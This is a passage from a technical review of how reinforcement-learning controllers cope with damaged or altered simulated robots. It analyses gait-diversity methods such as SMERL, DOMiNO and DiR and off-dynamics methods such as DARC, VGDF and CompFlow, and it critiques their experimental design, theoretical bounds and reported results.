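Results were also mixed when mass was altered. At half and double the normal mass, LDG scored 3,154 and 1,349 on the Hopper, and 5,999 and 5,284 on HalfCheetah. RMA with estimated parameters beat it on HalfCheetah at both masses, with 7,123 and 5,615. RMA with true parameters scored 2,747 on the Hopper at double mass, so the heavier robot could still hop much better than it did under LDG. On Walker2d, LDG scored about 5,340 whether joint damping was 0.3 or 2.2 times normal. Domain randomisation's score also changed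 by less than 2 per cent, which suggests that LDG's score held steady because damping hardly affects this robot.

### When is a fault unseen?

Xu and colleagues say that only the normal mass was used in training and that the altered masses were unseen. But their published training range for mass runs from 0.5 up to, but not including, 2.0. If they used that range here, it included half mass, and double mass was at its upper limit. If they held mass fixed when training for this test, both were new. The damping values of 0.3 and 2.2 are outside the published range in either case.

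A mass that never appeared in training can still affect the robot in much the same way as changes that did. Doubling the mass is much like halving the motors' strength, and the published training range for motor strength includes one half. Xu and colleagues found a related effect when they trained an encoder with varied masses and fixed damping. The encoder still arranged new damping values in order, apparently because both changes make the robot harder to move. They reasonably regard this as a strength of the method, but it also means that a list of parameters is not a reliable way to judge how novel a test is.

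Differences in training matter most when an adaptive controller has trained with faults and its baseline hasn't. For example, a context-based controller could train with five of HalfCheetah's motors disabled in turn, and a plain controller only on the healthy robot, before both are tested with the sixth motor disabled. If the context-based controller does better, the reason could be its context vector, or it could equally be a cautious gait that never relies on any single motor, which a controller without memory could also learn. A third controller, trained on the same five faults but without the context vector, would separate the two explanations. Its lead over the healthy-only controller would measure the benefit of training with faults, and the context-based controller's lead over it would measure the benefit of adjusting.

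Nagabandi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both included such a control, so their evidence for adjustment is stronger than if they had compared against a controller trained only on the nominal robot. The test on the six-legged physical robot went further by removing a leg, when training had varied only the ground. This change was fairly easy to handle because one motor on each side drives all three legs on that side. The robot could still walk after losing a leg, and the controller mainly had to correct its steering.

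## Choosing among several learned behaviours after a fault

A controller trained only on the healthy robot may still cope with a fault if it has learned more than one way to move. For example, a Walker2d that can both walk and hop on its left leg could switch to hopping when its right knee fails. Several methods train a set of gaits on the healthy robot, try each gait on the altered robot for one or more episodes, and keep the one with the highest return. The designer doesn't have to predict the fault, but the altered robot has to try the bad gaits as well as the good ones, so this is a few-shot test.

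### Rewarding gaits for being different

Ordinary training gives a controller no reason to learn a second gait. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, supply one with a method called SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning). Their policy network receives the robot's state and a label $z$ from one to five. Training draws a label at random for each episode, so the network learns one gait per label. A second network, the discriminator $q$, tries to guess the label from the robot's state. The reward at each step is

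$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big[R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $R(\pi_z)$ is the return of gait $z$, $R^*$ is the best return on the nominal robot and $p(z) = 1/5$. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

If the discriminator does no better than chance, $q$ is also 1/5 and the bonus is zero. If it assigns the right label a probability of 1, the bonus is $\log 5$, or about 1.6, which Kumar and colleagues multiply by $\alpha = 10$. A gait earns the bonus only while its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, because otherwise the network could earn it by learning five distinct behaviours that all make the robot fall.

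### Which faults the theory covers

The aim of SMERL is a set of gaits $\Pi$ that contains a good one for every altered robot $\mathcal{M}'$ in some range:

$$\max_{\Pi}\;\min_{\mathcal{M}'}\;\max_{\pi \in \Pi} R_{\mathcal{M}'}(\pi).$$

Kumar and colleagues argue that SMERL achieves this for an altered robot if the best policy for that robot loses no more than $\varepsilon$ on the nominal robot and produces the same movements on both. Their proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and at least as many labels as near-optimal policies. Five labels are far fewer than the proof requires for a robot with continuous joint angles.

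The conditions fit some faults better than others. Commands to a masked motor have no effect, so the best policy for the damaged robot can send that motor zeros. A healthy robot given the same commands would move in the same way. The theory therefore covers a dead motor if the healthy robot can run almost as well without using it. A change in mass nearly always breaks the second condition, because the same commands accelerate a heavier robot differently. Choosing among gaits may still help after a mass change, but the theory does not guarantee it.

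### What choosing a gait gained in the SMERL tests

Kumar and colleagues used variants of the standard tasks. Their HalfCheetah has to reach a point three metres away, and its reward at each step is minus the remaining distance. A HalfCheetah that never left the start would score −1,500 over the 500-step episode. Walker2d and Hopper keep their usual reward and get an additional reward for speed, up to 5 metres per second, in episodes of 200 steps.

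The tests added an obstacle, a force on one joint for five steps, or a motor failure that began at step 10 and lasted up to 100 steps. The failure disabled four of HalfCheetah's six motors, leaving only the feet working, and two motors on each of the other robots. At the standard time steps, 100 steps last 5 seconds on HalfCheetah but 0.8 seconds on Hopper and Walker2d. The motors then recovered, so this failure resembles a loose connector more than a permanent fault.

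Kumar and colleagues tried each gait once, then ran the best one five more times to compute the score. Over three training runs, SMERL matched or beat plain SAC on every robot and every type of test, whether SAC learned one gait or five. In the motor-failure test on Walker2d, however, a simpler method that always added the diversity bonus to the reward did better than SMERL.

Each gait's returns were published for one training run, and they show how much the choice of gait mattered. Under each disturbance, the table compares the gait that was best on the undisturbed robot with the gait that was best of all five under that disturbance.

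| Robot and test | Best gait when undisturbed | Same gait, disturbed | Best of five, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, obstacle 0.5 high | −72 | −69 | −69 |
| HalfCheetah, force of 300 | −72 | −424 | −223 |
| HalfCheetah, force of 900 | −72 | −1,283 | −1,238 |
| Walker2d, obstacle 0.5 high | 894 | 454 | 479 |
| Walker2d, force of 50 | 894 | 788 | 788 |
| Walker2d, force of 90 | 894 | 35 | 122 |
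| Hopper, obstacle 0.5 high | 664 | 528 | 562 |
| Hopper, force of 90 | 664 | 191 | 635 |

Changing gait helped most clearly for the Hopper under the strongest force, where a different gait kept almost all of the return the robot earned when undisturbed. HalfCheetah also benefited from changing gait at a force of 300. In the other rows, whether the robot did well or badly, it would have performed about the same with the gait it already preferred.

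Individual returns are also erratic. One Walker2d gait scored 19 at a force of 50 and 514 at a force of 70. A small difference in timing can probably determine whether the robot falls, so a single trial is an unreliable measure of how well a gait works.

### How many trials the robot needs

DOMiNO, a method from Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, uses more trials. It learns ten gaits and has no discriminator. For each gait $i$ it keeps $\psi^i$, the average of the robot's joint positions and speeds $\phi$, and pays a bonus of

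$$r_d^i(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\big(\psi^i - \psi^{j}\big),$$

where $j$ is the gait most similar to $i$. This rewards a gait for moving further in whatever direction already separates it from its nearest neighbour. The first gait trains on the ordinary reward alone. The method continually adjusts the weight of the bonus for the other nine so that each earns at least 90 per cent of the first gait's return.

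The tests used the walker from the DeepMind Control Suite, a different robot from Walker2d. One test repeatedly disabled two joints, and four others changed the robot or its surroundings. Zahavy and colleagues ran every gait for ten episodes on the altered robot, picked the best, and scored it over 40 new episodes. As the alterations grew larger, the ratio of DOMiNO's return to that of a single policy rose to between 1.5 and 2.

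Trying ten gaits ten times each takes 100 episodes on the altered robot, or up to 100,000 steps at the usual 1,000 steps per episode. Lyu and colleagues allow the same number of steps for relearning in one of their set-ups. On the standard HalfCheetah, this would mean 83 minutes of running with the fault, and on the Hopper up to 13. A fair comparison would be with a controller that retrains for the same 100,000 steps. However, Zahavy and colleagues found that about 30 trials in total were enough to beat the single policy, and that further trials added little.

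### Why the best of several looks too good

Suppose all the gaits in a set are equally good, with a true mean return of $\mu$, and that returns vary between episodes with standard deviation $\sigma$. An experimenter tries each of $n$ gaits for $k$ episodes and reports the highest average. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the expected result is

$$\mu + c_n\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $c_1 = 0$, $c_5 \approx 1.16$ and $c_{10} \approx 1.54$. With $\sigma = 500$ and one trial each, five identical gaits appear to gain about 580 points over a single gait, and ten appear to gain about 770. Ten trials each reduce the second figure to about 240. The winner was partly lucky, and its luck doesn't carry over to the next episode. New episodes for the final score, as in the SMERL and DOMiNO tests, remove this bias.

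Large sets of controllers have another advantage, which remains even when controllers are tested on new episodes. Training runs of the same algorithm often differ widely in quality, so the best of five controllers is usually better than a single one, whether or not the robot is damaged. This gain doesn't depend on a diversity bonus. To measure what the bonus adds, an experimenter needs a comparison set of the same size, trained without the bonus and given the same number of trials.

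Zahavy and colleagues also tested ten policies trained for reward alone, which did about as well as a single policy because they all learned the same gait. DOMiNO's lead therefore can't come from having ten attempts. But the ten policies shared one network and differed only in their label, so nothing in training made them behave differently. Separately trained networks start from different random weights and are harder to beat.

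### Diverse sets against separately trained controllers

Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021), in *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, made this harder comparison on HalfCheetah, though in the simulator Brax instead of MuJoCo. Their method trains two sets of network weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, together with every mixture of the two:

$$\theta = z\,\theta_1 + (1 - z)\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le z \le 1.$$

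All the mixtures have to run well on the nominal robot. A penalty keeps $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from becoming alike, but nothing rewards the gaits for looking different. Gaya and colleagues expected policies with different weights to use the observations differently, and so to react differently once the robot changed.

They found some support for this. A classifier trained to identify which of five mixtures was controlling the robot was right 82 per cent of the time on the unaltered HalfCheetah and 87 per cent on altered ones.

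The table gives mean returns on robots with one type of body part enlarged to the "big" size in Gym-extensions. It also gives the average over all 16 altered robots, some of which had changed gravity or friction. Gaya and colleagues tried each policy for one episode, which they considered enough because the simulation was deterministic. Random variation between trials therefore shouldn't inflate these scores.

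| Enlarged part | Single policy | Best of 5 trained separately | Best of 5 mixtures | Best of 20 mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | 7,433 | 8,115 | 8,895 | 9,096 |
| Shins | 7,274 | 7,992 | 8,879 | 9,036 |
| Thighs | 7,963 | 9,331 | 10,054 | 10,521 |
| Torso | 7,091 | 8,942 | 9,834 | 10,084 |
| Average of all 16 robots | 7,697 | 9,410 | 10,413 | 10,691 |

On average, five separately trained policies achieved 63 per cent of the five mixtures' gain over a single policy. Much of that improvement may come from discarding poor training runs, since the single policy's return on the robot with enlarged feet had a standard deviation of almost 2,000 between runs. The mixtures still scored about 1,000 points higher than the separate policies and needed only a fifth as much training. But without the five policies' returns on the nominal HalfCheetah, it is unclear how much of that lead reflects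 better running in general.

Raising the number of mixtures from five to 20 added less than 3 per cent to the average. But the average for a rival method that uses a discriminator fell from 9,680 with ten gaits to 8,933 with 20, probably because the network could not learn so many distinct gaits well.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, tested permanently disabled joints. Their method, DiR (diversity in regulation), trains ten policies one after another. For each finished policy it also trains an inverse model $T_i$, which looks at two consecutive states and predicts the action that policy $i$ took between them. Policy number $k$ then earns

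$$r + \frac{\alpha}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\big[-\log T_i\big(a \mid f(s), f(s')\big)\big],$$

so it gains by choosing actions that the earlier policies would not have chosen. The function $f$ hides part of the state, such as the angles and speeds of Walker2d's right leg. With the full state, the two snapshots would almost determine the action, whichever policy was in control. Hiding the leg leaves room for disagreement about how to use it.

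The control, Multi, is ten PPO policies trained separately with no bonus. Xu and colleagues trained each set of policies eight times, ran every policy for 20 episodes on the damaged robot and reported the best one's performance. They don't mention scoring the best policy on new episodes. Choosing and scoring it on the same episodes would inflate its result, but with 20 episodes per policy, the bias is at most about a third of the standard deviation between episodes.

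| Damage | Multi | SMERL | DiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, right knee | 2,868 ± 315 | 2,308 ± 221 | 3,060 ± 199 |
| Walker2d, right foot | 1,006 ± 1 | 1,010 ± 7 | 1,342 ± 410 |
| Ant, one ankle | 1,119 ± 198 | 1,177 ± 220 | 1,365 ± 312 |
| Ant, one hip | 2,222 ± 460 | 2,148 ± 642 | 2,534 ± 276 |

DiR has the highest mean in every row, but most of its leads over Multi are smaller than the variation between runs. SMERL does worse than Multi on Walker2d's damaged knee. That result is weak evidence against SMERL itself, because Xu and colleagues rebuilt it on PPO, whereas Kumar and colleagues designed it for SAC. Gaya and colleagues also considered SMERL a poor match for PPO, since it needs the return of a complete episode to determine whether the bonus applies.

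The separate policies may have done so well because they already behaved differently from one another. On Walker2d, Multi scored 76.4 on a measure of this difference, compared with 77.1 for SMERL and 78.4 for DiR.

The scores for Walker2d with a damaged foot also need careful interpretation, because a robot that stands still for a full episode collects 1,000 points for staying upright. Multi and SMERL had therefore probably found a policy that stood in place. DiR's higher mean and wide spread suggest that it found a walking gait in only some of its runs. On a Hopper with a disabled foot, SMERL and DiR both scored between 999 and 1,000, so choosing among ten policies apparently produced no hopping.

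### Larger collections of gaits

Quality-diversity algorithms, many of which come from evolutionary computing, can collect far more than ten gaits. *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the experimenter picks a few measures of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell stores the best policy found so far with that behaviour. Wan and colleagues add a reward for episodes that land in an empty cell. They give leg damage as one reason to build such a collection, since a robot could look up a gait that hops on its healthy leg.

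*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) replaces the grid with one policy, QDAC, that takes the desired behaviour as an input. For a two-legged robot, the input might specify that the first foot is on the ground 10 per cent of the time and the second foot 60 per cent. Training rewards speed but gives more weight to matching the desired behaviour whenever the policy strays too far from it. After a fault, the robot can try different inputs without retraining.

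In Brax, Grillotti and colleagues weakened the motor in a simulated humanoid's left knee by varying amounts. With the motor fully disabled, their method, QDAC, still had a return above 5,000. PPGA, which combines PPO with an evolutionary search, outperformed QDAC on this test. In a hurdles test, a version of QDAC that trains its policy on the predictions of a learned model cleared higher hurdles than the rival methods.

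Grillotti and colleagues compared QDAC only with other methods that seek varied behaviour, including reduced versions of QDAC itself. Their results show how these methods compare with one another, but not whether QDAC would beat an equally large set of humanoid controllers trained separately for speed. Choosing among ten such controllers would also take far fewer trials than searching through hundreds of possible requests.

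## Learning from limited data on the altered robot

Choosing among ready-made gaits fails if none of them suits the damaged body. A controller can instead keep learning on the altered robot, but learning from scratch takes far more than a few dozen trials. *Off-dynamics reinforcement learning* supplements the limited data from the altered robot with plentiful data from another version of it, usually the unaltered one.

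That extra data can mislead as well as help. Algorithms such as SAC learn a value function $V(s)$, which estimates the discounted return from state $s$ onwards. Each recorded transition supplies a target for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s').$$

If a command swung the nominal HalfCheetah's thigh forward, $s'$ is a mid-stride state and the target is high. The same command has little effect on a robot with a locked thigh, but training on the old transition still uses the high target for that command.

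Data from the nominal robot and the altered robot can each be live or a fixed recording, which makes four settings. ODRL, the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, covers all four. It allows a million steps on the nominal robot, and either 100,000 steps on the altered robot or 5,000 recorded transitions from it. When the altered robot's data is recorded, training stops after 500,000 updates, because training longer on so few transitions may cause overfitting.

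### Correcting the reward with two classifiers

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers). It trains the controller on the nominal robot but reduces the reward for movements that the altered robot could not make.

The derivation compares two probability distributions over complete runs $\tau$. In the ideal one, a run is likely if the altered robot could produce it and if it earns a high reward:

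$$p(\tau) \propto \rho_0(s_1) \prod_t P_{\text{tar}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big).$$

Practice on the nominal robot produces runs with probability

$$q(\tau) = \rho_0(s_1) \prod_t P_{\text{src}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

DARC brings $q$ as close as possible to $p$ by minimising the average of $\log(q/p)$ over practice runs. The starting-state terms cancel, and the remaining problem is to maximise

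$$\mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \big[\, r_t - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \Delta r_t \,\big], \qquad \Delta r = \log \frac{P_{\text{tar}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{src}}(s' \mid s,a)} .$$

SAC already maximises the reward plus the $-\log \pi$ term, which encourages random actions, so only the correction $\Delta r$ is new. It is zero when both robots respond to a command the same way, and strongly negative when the nominal robot moves in a way that the altered one rarely would.

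Nobody knows the two transition probabilities, so DARC estimates their ratio with classifiers. One classifier sees the whole transition and estimates the probability $C$ that it came from the altered robot. The other sees only the state and action and estimates the same probability, $c$. By Bayes' rule, seeing the next state multiplies the odds by exactly the ratio that DARC needs:

$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{P_{\text{tar}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{src}}(s' \mid s,a)} \cdot \frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta r = \log\frac{C}{1-C} - \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

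For example, suppose that the posture and the command fit both robots equally well, so $c = 0.5$. The thigh then swings through 20 degrees, and the other classifier assigns a 1 per cent probability that this movement came from the robot with the locked thigh. The correction is $\log(0.01/0.99)$, or about −4.6, which cancels HalfCheetah's reward for a step at 4.6 metres per second.

Without $c$, the controller would also lose reward for any posture that is more common in the nominal robot's data. Leaving out this classifier made DARC considerably worse on a robot arm with a broken joint. Eysenbach and colleagues also add random noise to the classifiers' inputs to keep them from overfitting to the few transitions from the altered robot.

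For the first 100,000 steps on the arm, the researchers recorded the correction $\Delta r$ but didn't include it in the reward. $\Delta r$ fell steadily, which showed that the controller was learning to rely on the joint that the target arm couldn't use. Once the researchers included $\Delta r$ in the reward, it rose again and reached zero after about a million steps.

DARC was also tested on a HalfCheetah and an Ant, each with a crippled joint, and on a HalfCheetah with an obstacle blocking its path backwards. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat a controller trained directly on the target robot, using a fifth to a tenth as much experience on that robot. It used the target data only to train its classifiers. But on the arm and the crippled HalfCheetah, continuing to train the nominal controller on the broken robot worked about as well.

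### Where DARC's assumptions fail

DARC's theory requires the best controller for the altered robot to earn a similar return on the nominal robot. As in SMERL's theory, a dead motor can meet this condition, but a jammed knee may not, because the best gait for the damaged robot might put weight on the jammed knee, and a healthy knee would fold under the same commands.

The method also assumes that the nominal robot could produce every transition that the altered one can. In a deterministic simulator, a given state and command lead to exactly one next state, so the assumption holds only where the alteration makes no difference. Eysenbach and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. The nominal robot's physics must be random enough for the assumption to hold, for example because the experimenter adds noise.

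The same difficulty affects a performance guarantee in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, which builds on earlier results of this kind. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then for any policy

$$J_{\text{tar}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{src}}(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(P_{\text{src}}, P_{\text{tar}})\big].$$

The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 if both robots give the same probabilities for the next state and 1 if their possible next states don't overlap. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits on the source robot.

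At $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, the factor multiplying the average distance is 19,800 $r_{\max}$. The highest possible discounted return is $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 $r_{\max}$, so even for a perfect source controller, the guaranteed return drops to zero once the average distance reaches 100/19,800, about 0.005. Rewards are never negative here, so a guarantee of zero adds no information. The paper's main text defines performance as average reward per step, but this factor applies to the discounted sum used in the proof. The proof also includes an unnecessary factor of 2, since values lie between 0 and 100 $r_{\max}$, but removing it only raises the limit to about 0.01.

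MuJoCo's physics is almost perfectly repeatable, so $D_{\text{TV}}$ is close to 1 wherever the two robots' next states differ, even by a micrometre. The average distance is then roughly the share of steps on which the alteration has any effect. The guarantee already disappears when a gait hits a narrowed joint limit once in 200 steps. A heavier torso affects practically every step, so adding one gram makes the bound useless, although the return would hardly change. Because the bound can't distinguish a harmless alteration from a disastrous one, it gives no reason to expect failure.

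DARC's correction has the same problem in a worse form, because it is the logarithm of a ratio, which is minus infinity when the numerator is zero. In practice, the classifiers are smooth and their inputs noisy, which blurs the two next states until they overlap. How heavily DARC penalises a movement therefore depends partly on the amount of noise. DARA, a version of DARC for recorded data, limits the correction directly. Lyu and colleagues clip it to between −10 and 10 and then multiply it by 0.1.

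### Keeping the transitions whose value fits

A second bound in the value-guided filtering paper replaces the distance between next states with the difference in their value on the altered robot:

$$J_{\text{tar}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{src}}(\pi) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{src}}}V_{\text{tar}}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{tar}}}V_{\text{tar}}(s')\,\big|\Big].$$

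At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is only 99. A HalfCheetah that earns 5 points per step has a discounted return of 500, so the guarantee stays positive while the average value difference is below about 5. This means the alteration can set the robot back by an average of about one step's worth of running at every step. Adding a gram to the torso now barely lowers the guarantee. However, $V_{\text{tar}}$ is the value on the altered robot, which the algorithm has too little data to estimate accurately.

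Value-guided data filtering (VGDF) works with an estimate. It trains seven networks on the altered robot's data to predict that robot's next state. For each transition from the nominal robot, it then

1. asks the seven networks where the same action would have taken the altered robot,
2. estimates the value of each predicted state and fits a bell curve to the seven values,
3. reads off how likely the value of the nominal robot's actual next state is under that curve, and
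4. keeps the transition if it ranks in the top 25 per cent of its batch.

Two different next states can pass this test if they are equally good for the agent. In a small grid world, DARC heavily penalised moves through a doorway because they led to different squares in the two versions of the grid, and its agent never left the room. VGDF kept those moves, and its agent reached the goal.

The ranking also favours familiar situations. If the seven values have a standard deviation of 1, a value one point from their mean has a likelihood of 0.24. If the standard deviation is 10, even a value equal to the mean has a likelihood of only 0.04. VGDF therefore tends to discard old transitions from situations where it has little data from the altered robot, although those might be the most useful ones. Because it always keeps a quarter of each batch, it also keeps some poor transitions when the robots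 are very different and discards good ones when they are nearly the same.

### Eight altered robots, and a surprisingly good baseline

The main experiments used the same budgets of a million and 100,000 steps, with five runs per task. HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant each had two altered versions, one with restricted joints and one with resized parts. The Hopper's "big head" mostly changed its mass. Its torso radius grew from 5 to 12.5 centimetres, which at the default density makes the torso about 28 kg and the whole robot two and a half times its normal weight.

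Controllers trained only on the nominal robots barely worked on the altered ones. On four of the eight tasks, VGDF matched or beat a controller trained on the altered robot for a million steps, ten times as much target data as VGDF used. DARC was competitive on only two tasks. Fine-tuning, which trains the nominal controller for another 100,000 steps on the altered robot, beat VGDF on two tasks.

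The Mix baseline trained on all the nominal data without filtering it. Half of every training batch came from the altered robot, so with ten times as much nominal data, each altered transition counted about ten times as heavily as a nominal one. Mix did exceptionally well on the joint faults but failed on the limb changes.

*Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* attributes this pattern to joint faults being smaller changes than limb changes. But by the paper's own measure, the average likelihood from step 3, the joint faults are the larger changes on all four robots. One possible explanation is that many nominal transitions involve joint angles that the broken robot can't reach. These transitions increase the measured difference, but the accuracy of their values matters little for a controller that never gets into those postures. A resized limb changes the ground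 contacts in postures that the robot does use.

The case for comparing values is also weaker than the main results suggest. The researchers tested an alternative that kept the nominal transitions with the highest estimated value, whether or not that value fitted the altered robot. VGDF did better than this alternative on only four of the eight tasks. It did better than filtering by DARC-style classifiers on three of four tasks.

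Another experiment replaced the live nominal robot with a recording of a moderately good controller. In this experiment, VGDF also learned to imitate the recorded actions. H2O, the main competing method, uses DARC's classifiers to adjust how much each recorded transition counts. The table gives mean returns on the altered robots. The "No practice" controller was trained only on the recording, while the other three had 100,000 steps on the altered robot.

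| Altered robot | No practice | Equal mixing | H2O | VGDF with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, broken back thigh | 1,128 | 2,439 | 5,761 | 4,834 |
| HalfCheetah, no thighs | 361 | 2,211 | 3,023 | 3,910 |
| Hopper, broken hips | 155 | 2,607 | 2,435 | 2,785 |
| Hopper, short feet | 399 | 2,144 | 868 | 3,060 |
| Walker2d, broken right thigh | 1,453 | 709 | 3,743 | 3,000 |
| Walker2d, no right thigh | 975 | 872 | 2,600 | 3,293 |

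VGDF did best on every resized robot, and H2O did best on two of the three joint faults. Equal mixing no longer did well on joint faults in general, and on the Walker2d with a broken thigh it scored less than half as much as the controller with no practice. Its success in the main experiments may therefore have depended on live access to the nominal robot, which let the controller keep collecting data about its latest gait.

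Data from the unaltered robot helps most when there is little data from the altered one. On a PyBullet Hopper with an enlarged torso, VGDF scored 957 after 20,000 steps on the altered robot, while fine-tuning scored 240. After 100,000 steps, the scores were 1,006 and 869. In the 20,000-step comparison, VGDF also had only a fifth as many steps on the unaltered robot as fine-tuning.

### What ODRL found

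Each new method had been tested on its own set of altered robots, so Lyu and colleagues built a common set. It has 20 versions of each of the four robots: four with changed friction, four with changed gravity, six with restricted joints and six with resized parts.

Running every method on all 80 robots would have taken too much computation, so the main comparison with live access to both the nominal and altered robots used only 16, all of them versions of Ant or Walker2d, with five runs each. No method was best on every robot, but PAR was best overall, and VGDF was about as good. PAR trains an encoder on the altered robot's data to predict a compressed version of the next state, then lowers the reward for nominal transitions that it predicts badly. Lyu and several colleagues had also developed PAR. They ran most methods with a single group of settings, so different settings could change the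 ranking.

Plain SAC, trained on equal amounts of data from both robots with no correction, did well on many tasks. Fine-tuning often did poorly on resized limbs and changed gravity. With recorded data from the nominal robot, RLPD did better than the specialised methods on many tasks. RLPD is a general method for combining old and new data, and it ignores differences in physics. A new correction method therefore has to outperform careful mixing of the two robots' data before its gains can be attributed to the correction.

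Recordings of an expert on the nominal robot often led to worse controllers than recordings of mixed quality. Part of the reason is probably that an expert rarely stumbles, so its recordings cover few of the awkward states in which a damaged robot spends much of its time. Lyu and colleagues also point to limited coverage as a problem with recorded source data.

A larger alteration was not always harder either. Almost every method did well on an Ant whose ankles kept only a fifth of their range of motion, even with just 5,000 recorded transitions from it. The nearly rigid ankles may have acted as braces. The scores are also relative to an expert on the same altered robot, so a high score may mean that the method came close to an expert whose own return was low.

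Lyu and colleagues found that a controller's return on the nominal robot didn't predict its return on the altered one. On an Ant with half the normal friction, VGDF's controller did well on the altered robot and poorly on the nominal one, and DARC's did the reverse. They checked this on only two tasks, which is enough to show that nobody should choose a controller for a damaged robot by its score on the healthy one, but not how often the two scores disagree.

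### When the altered robot supplies the data

Many studies of recorded data, including those of Wen and colleagues and both papers led by Qiao, reverse ODRL's direction by drawing plentiful data from altered robots and testing on the nominal robot. Won and colleagues (2026) keep ODRL's direction.

ODRL tests whether a healthy robot's experience helps to control a damaged one. The reversed studies test whether recordings from non-standard robots can replace missing recordings from a standard one. This is useful to know for anyone with an inaccurate simulator or a fleet of worn machines, but the results don't show how well a controller copes with damage, because the test robot is undamaged.

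For joint faults, the reversed problem, in which the old data comes from the broken robot and the target is the healthy one, may also be easier. A broken joint moves just like a healthy one except near its narrowed limits, so most of the broken robot's transitions are also correct for the healthy robot, though they cover only part of its range. In ODRL, the old data comes from the healthy robot and includes movements that the broken robot can't make. Mass changes don't create this difference between the two directions.

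Wen and colleagues' method, IGDF, trains two encoders, $\phi$ and $\psi$, and scores a transition by how well they agree:

$$h(s,a,s') = \exp\big(\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s')\big).$$

Training raises the score of real transitions from the target robot and lowers the score when the next state comes from the other robot's recording. IGDF then keeps the source transitions with the highest scores. Both encodings have length 1, so the score $h$ lies between $1/e$ and $e$, whereas DARC's correction can grow without bound. One weakness is that the false next states come from unrelated moments. An encoder can reject most of them because they don't follow from the current posture on any robot, without learning what distinguishes the target's body.

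The table averages normalised scores over nine recordings, three each for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The full recordings come from D4RL, a standard collection, and every method except the full-data reference used only a tenth of that data. All the methods are built on IQL, an algorithm that learns from recordings. SRPO, a competing method, favours states that are common in the data from both robots.

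| Extra data from robots with | Plain mixing | DARA | SRPO | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changed body mass | 39.0 | 60.7 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| noisy joints | 42.3 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 72.8 |
| broken thighs | 51.0 | 37.2 | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| resized parts | 48.0 | 25.8 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| *None, a tenth of the target data* | 59.0 | | | |
| *None, all of the target data* | 81.6 | | | |

IGDF has the best average in every row, but it did not always beat training without the altered robots' data. IQL scored 59.0 on the tenth of the target data alone, and plain mixing did worse than that in all four cases. For broken thighs and resized parts, IGDF did no better than that baseline. Its filter prevented the harm that plain mixing does, but the million extra transitions hardly helped.

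The altered-mass and noisy-joint data helped, mostly on two recordings from which IQL had learned very little. On one Walker2d recording, the altered-mass data raised the score from 12.3 to 79.2. Wen and colleagues' headline result, that IGDF reaches 89.2 per cent of full-data performance with a tenth of the data, comes from the noisy joints. The same calculation gives about 75 per cent for broken thighs and 73 per cent for resized parts.

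### Measuring how far apart the next states are

*Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with the non-overlapping next states directly. Its method, CompFlow, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one probability distribution has to move to become the other. If each robot has exactly one next state, this is the distance between those two states, so states a micrometre apart have a Wasserstein distance of one micrometre.

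To estimate this distance from little data, CompFlow starts with a model of the original robot, for which data is plentiful. This model is a flow, a network trained to move random points step by step until they match the recorded next states. A second flow moves the first flow's predictions to the altered robot's next states, so it only has to learn what the alteration changed. The root-mean-square length of this second movement is the estimated gap $\hat\Delta(s,a)$. Kong and colleagues prove that this method has a tighter error bound than learning from scratch if the original robot's predicted next states are closer than random noise to the altered robot's true next states, which should hold for any mild alteration.

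CompFlow keeps old transitions whose gap is below a threshold. On the robot with little data, it picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat\Delta(s,a),$$

so the controller goes looking for situations where the two robots behave differently. That makes sense, because the old recording is no substitute for new data there. On a physical robot it could also mean repeatedly loading the damaged joint to see what happens.

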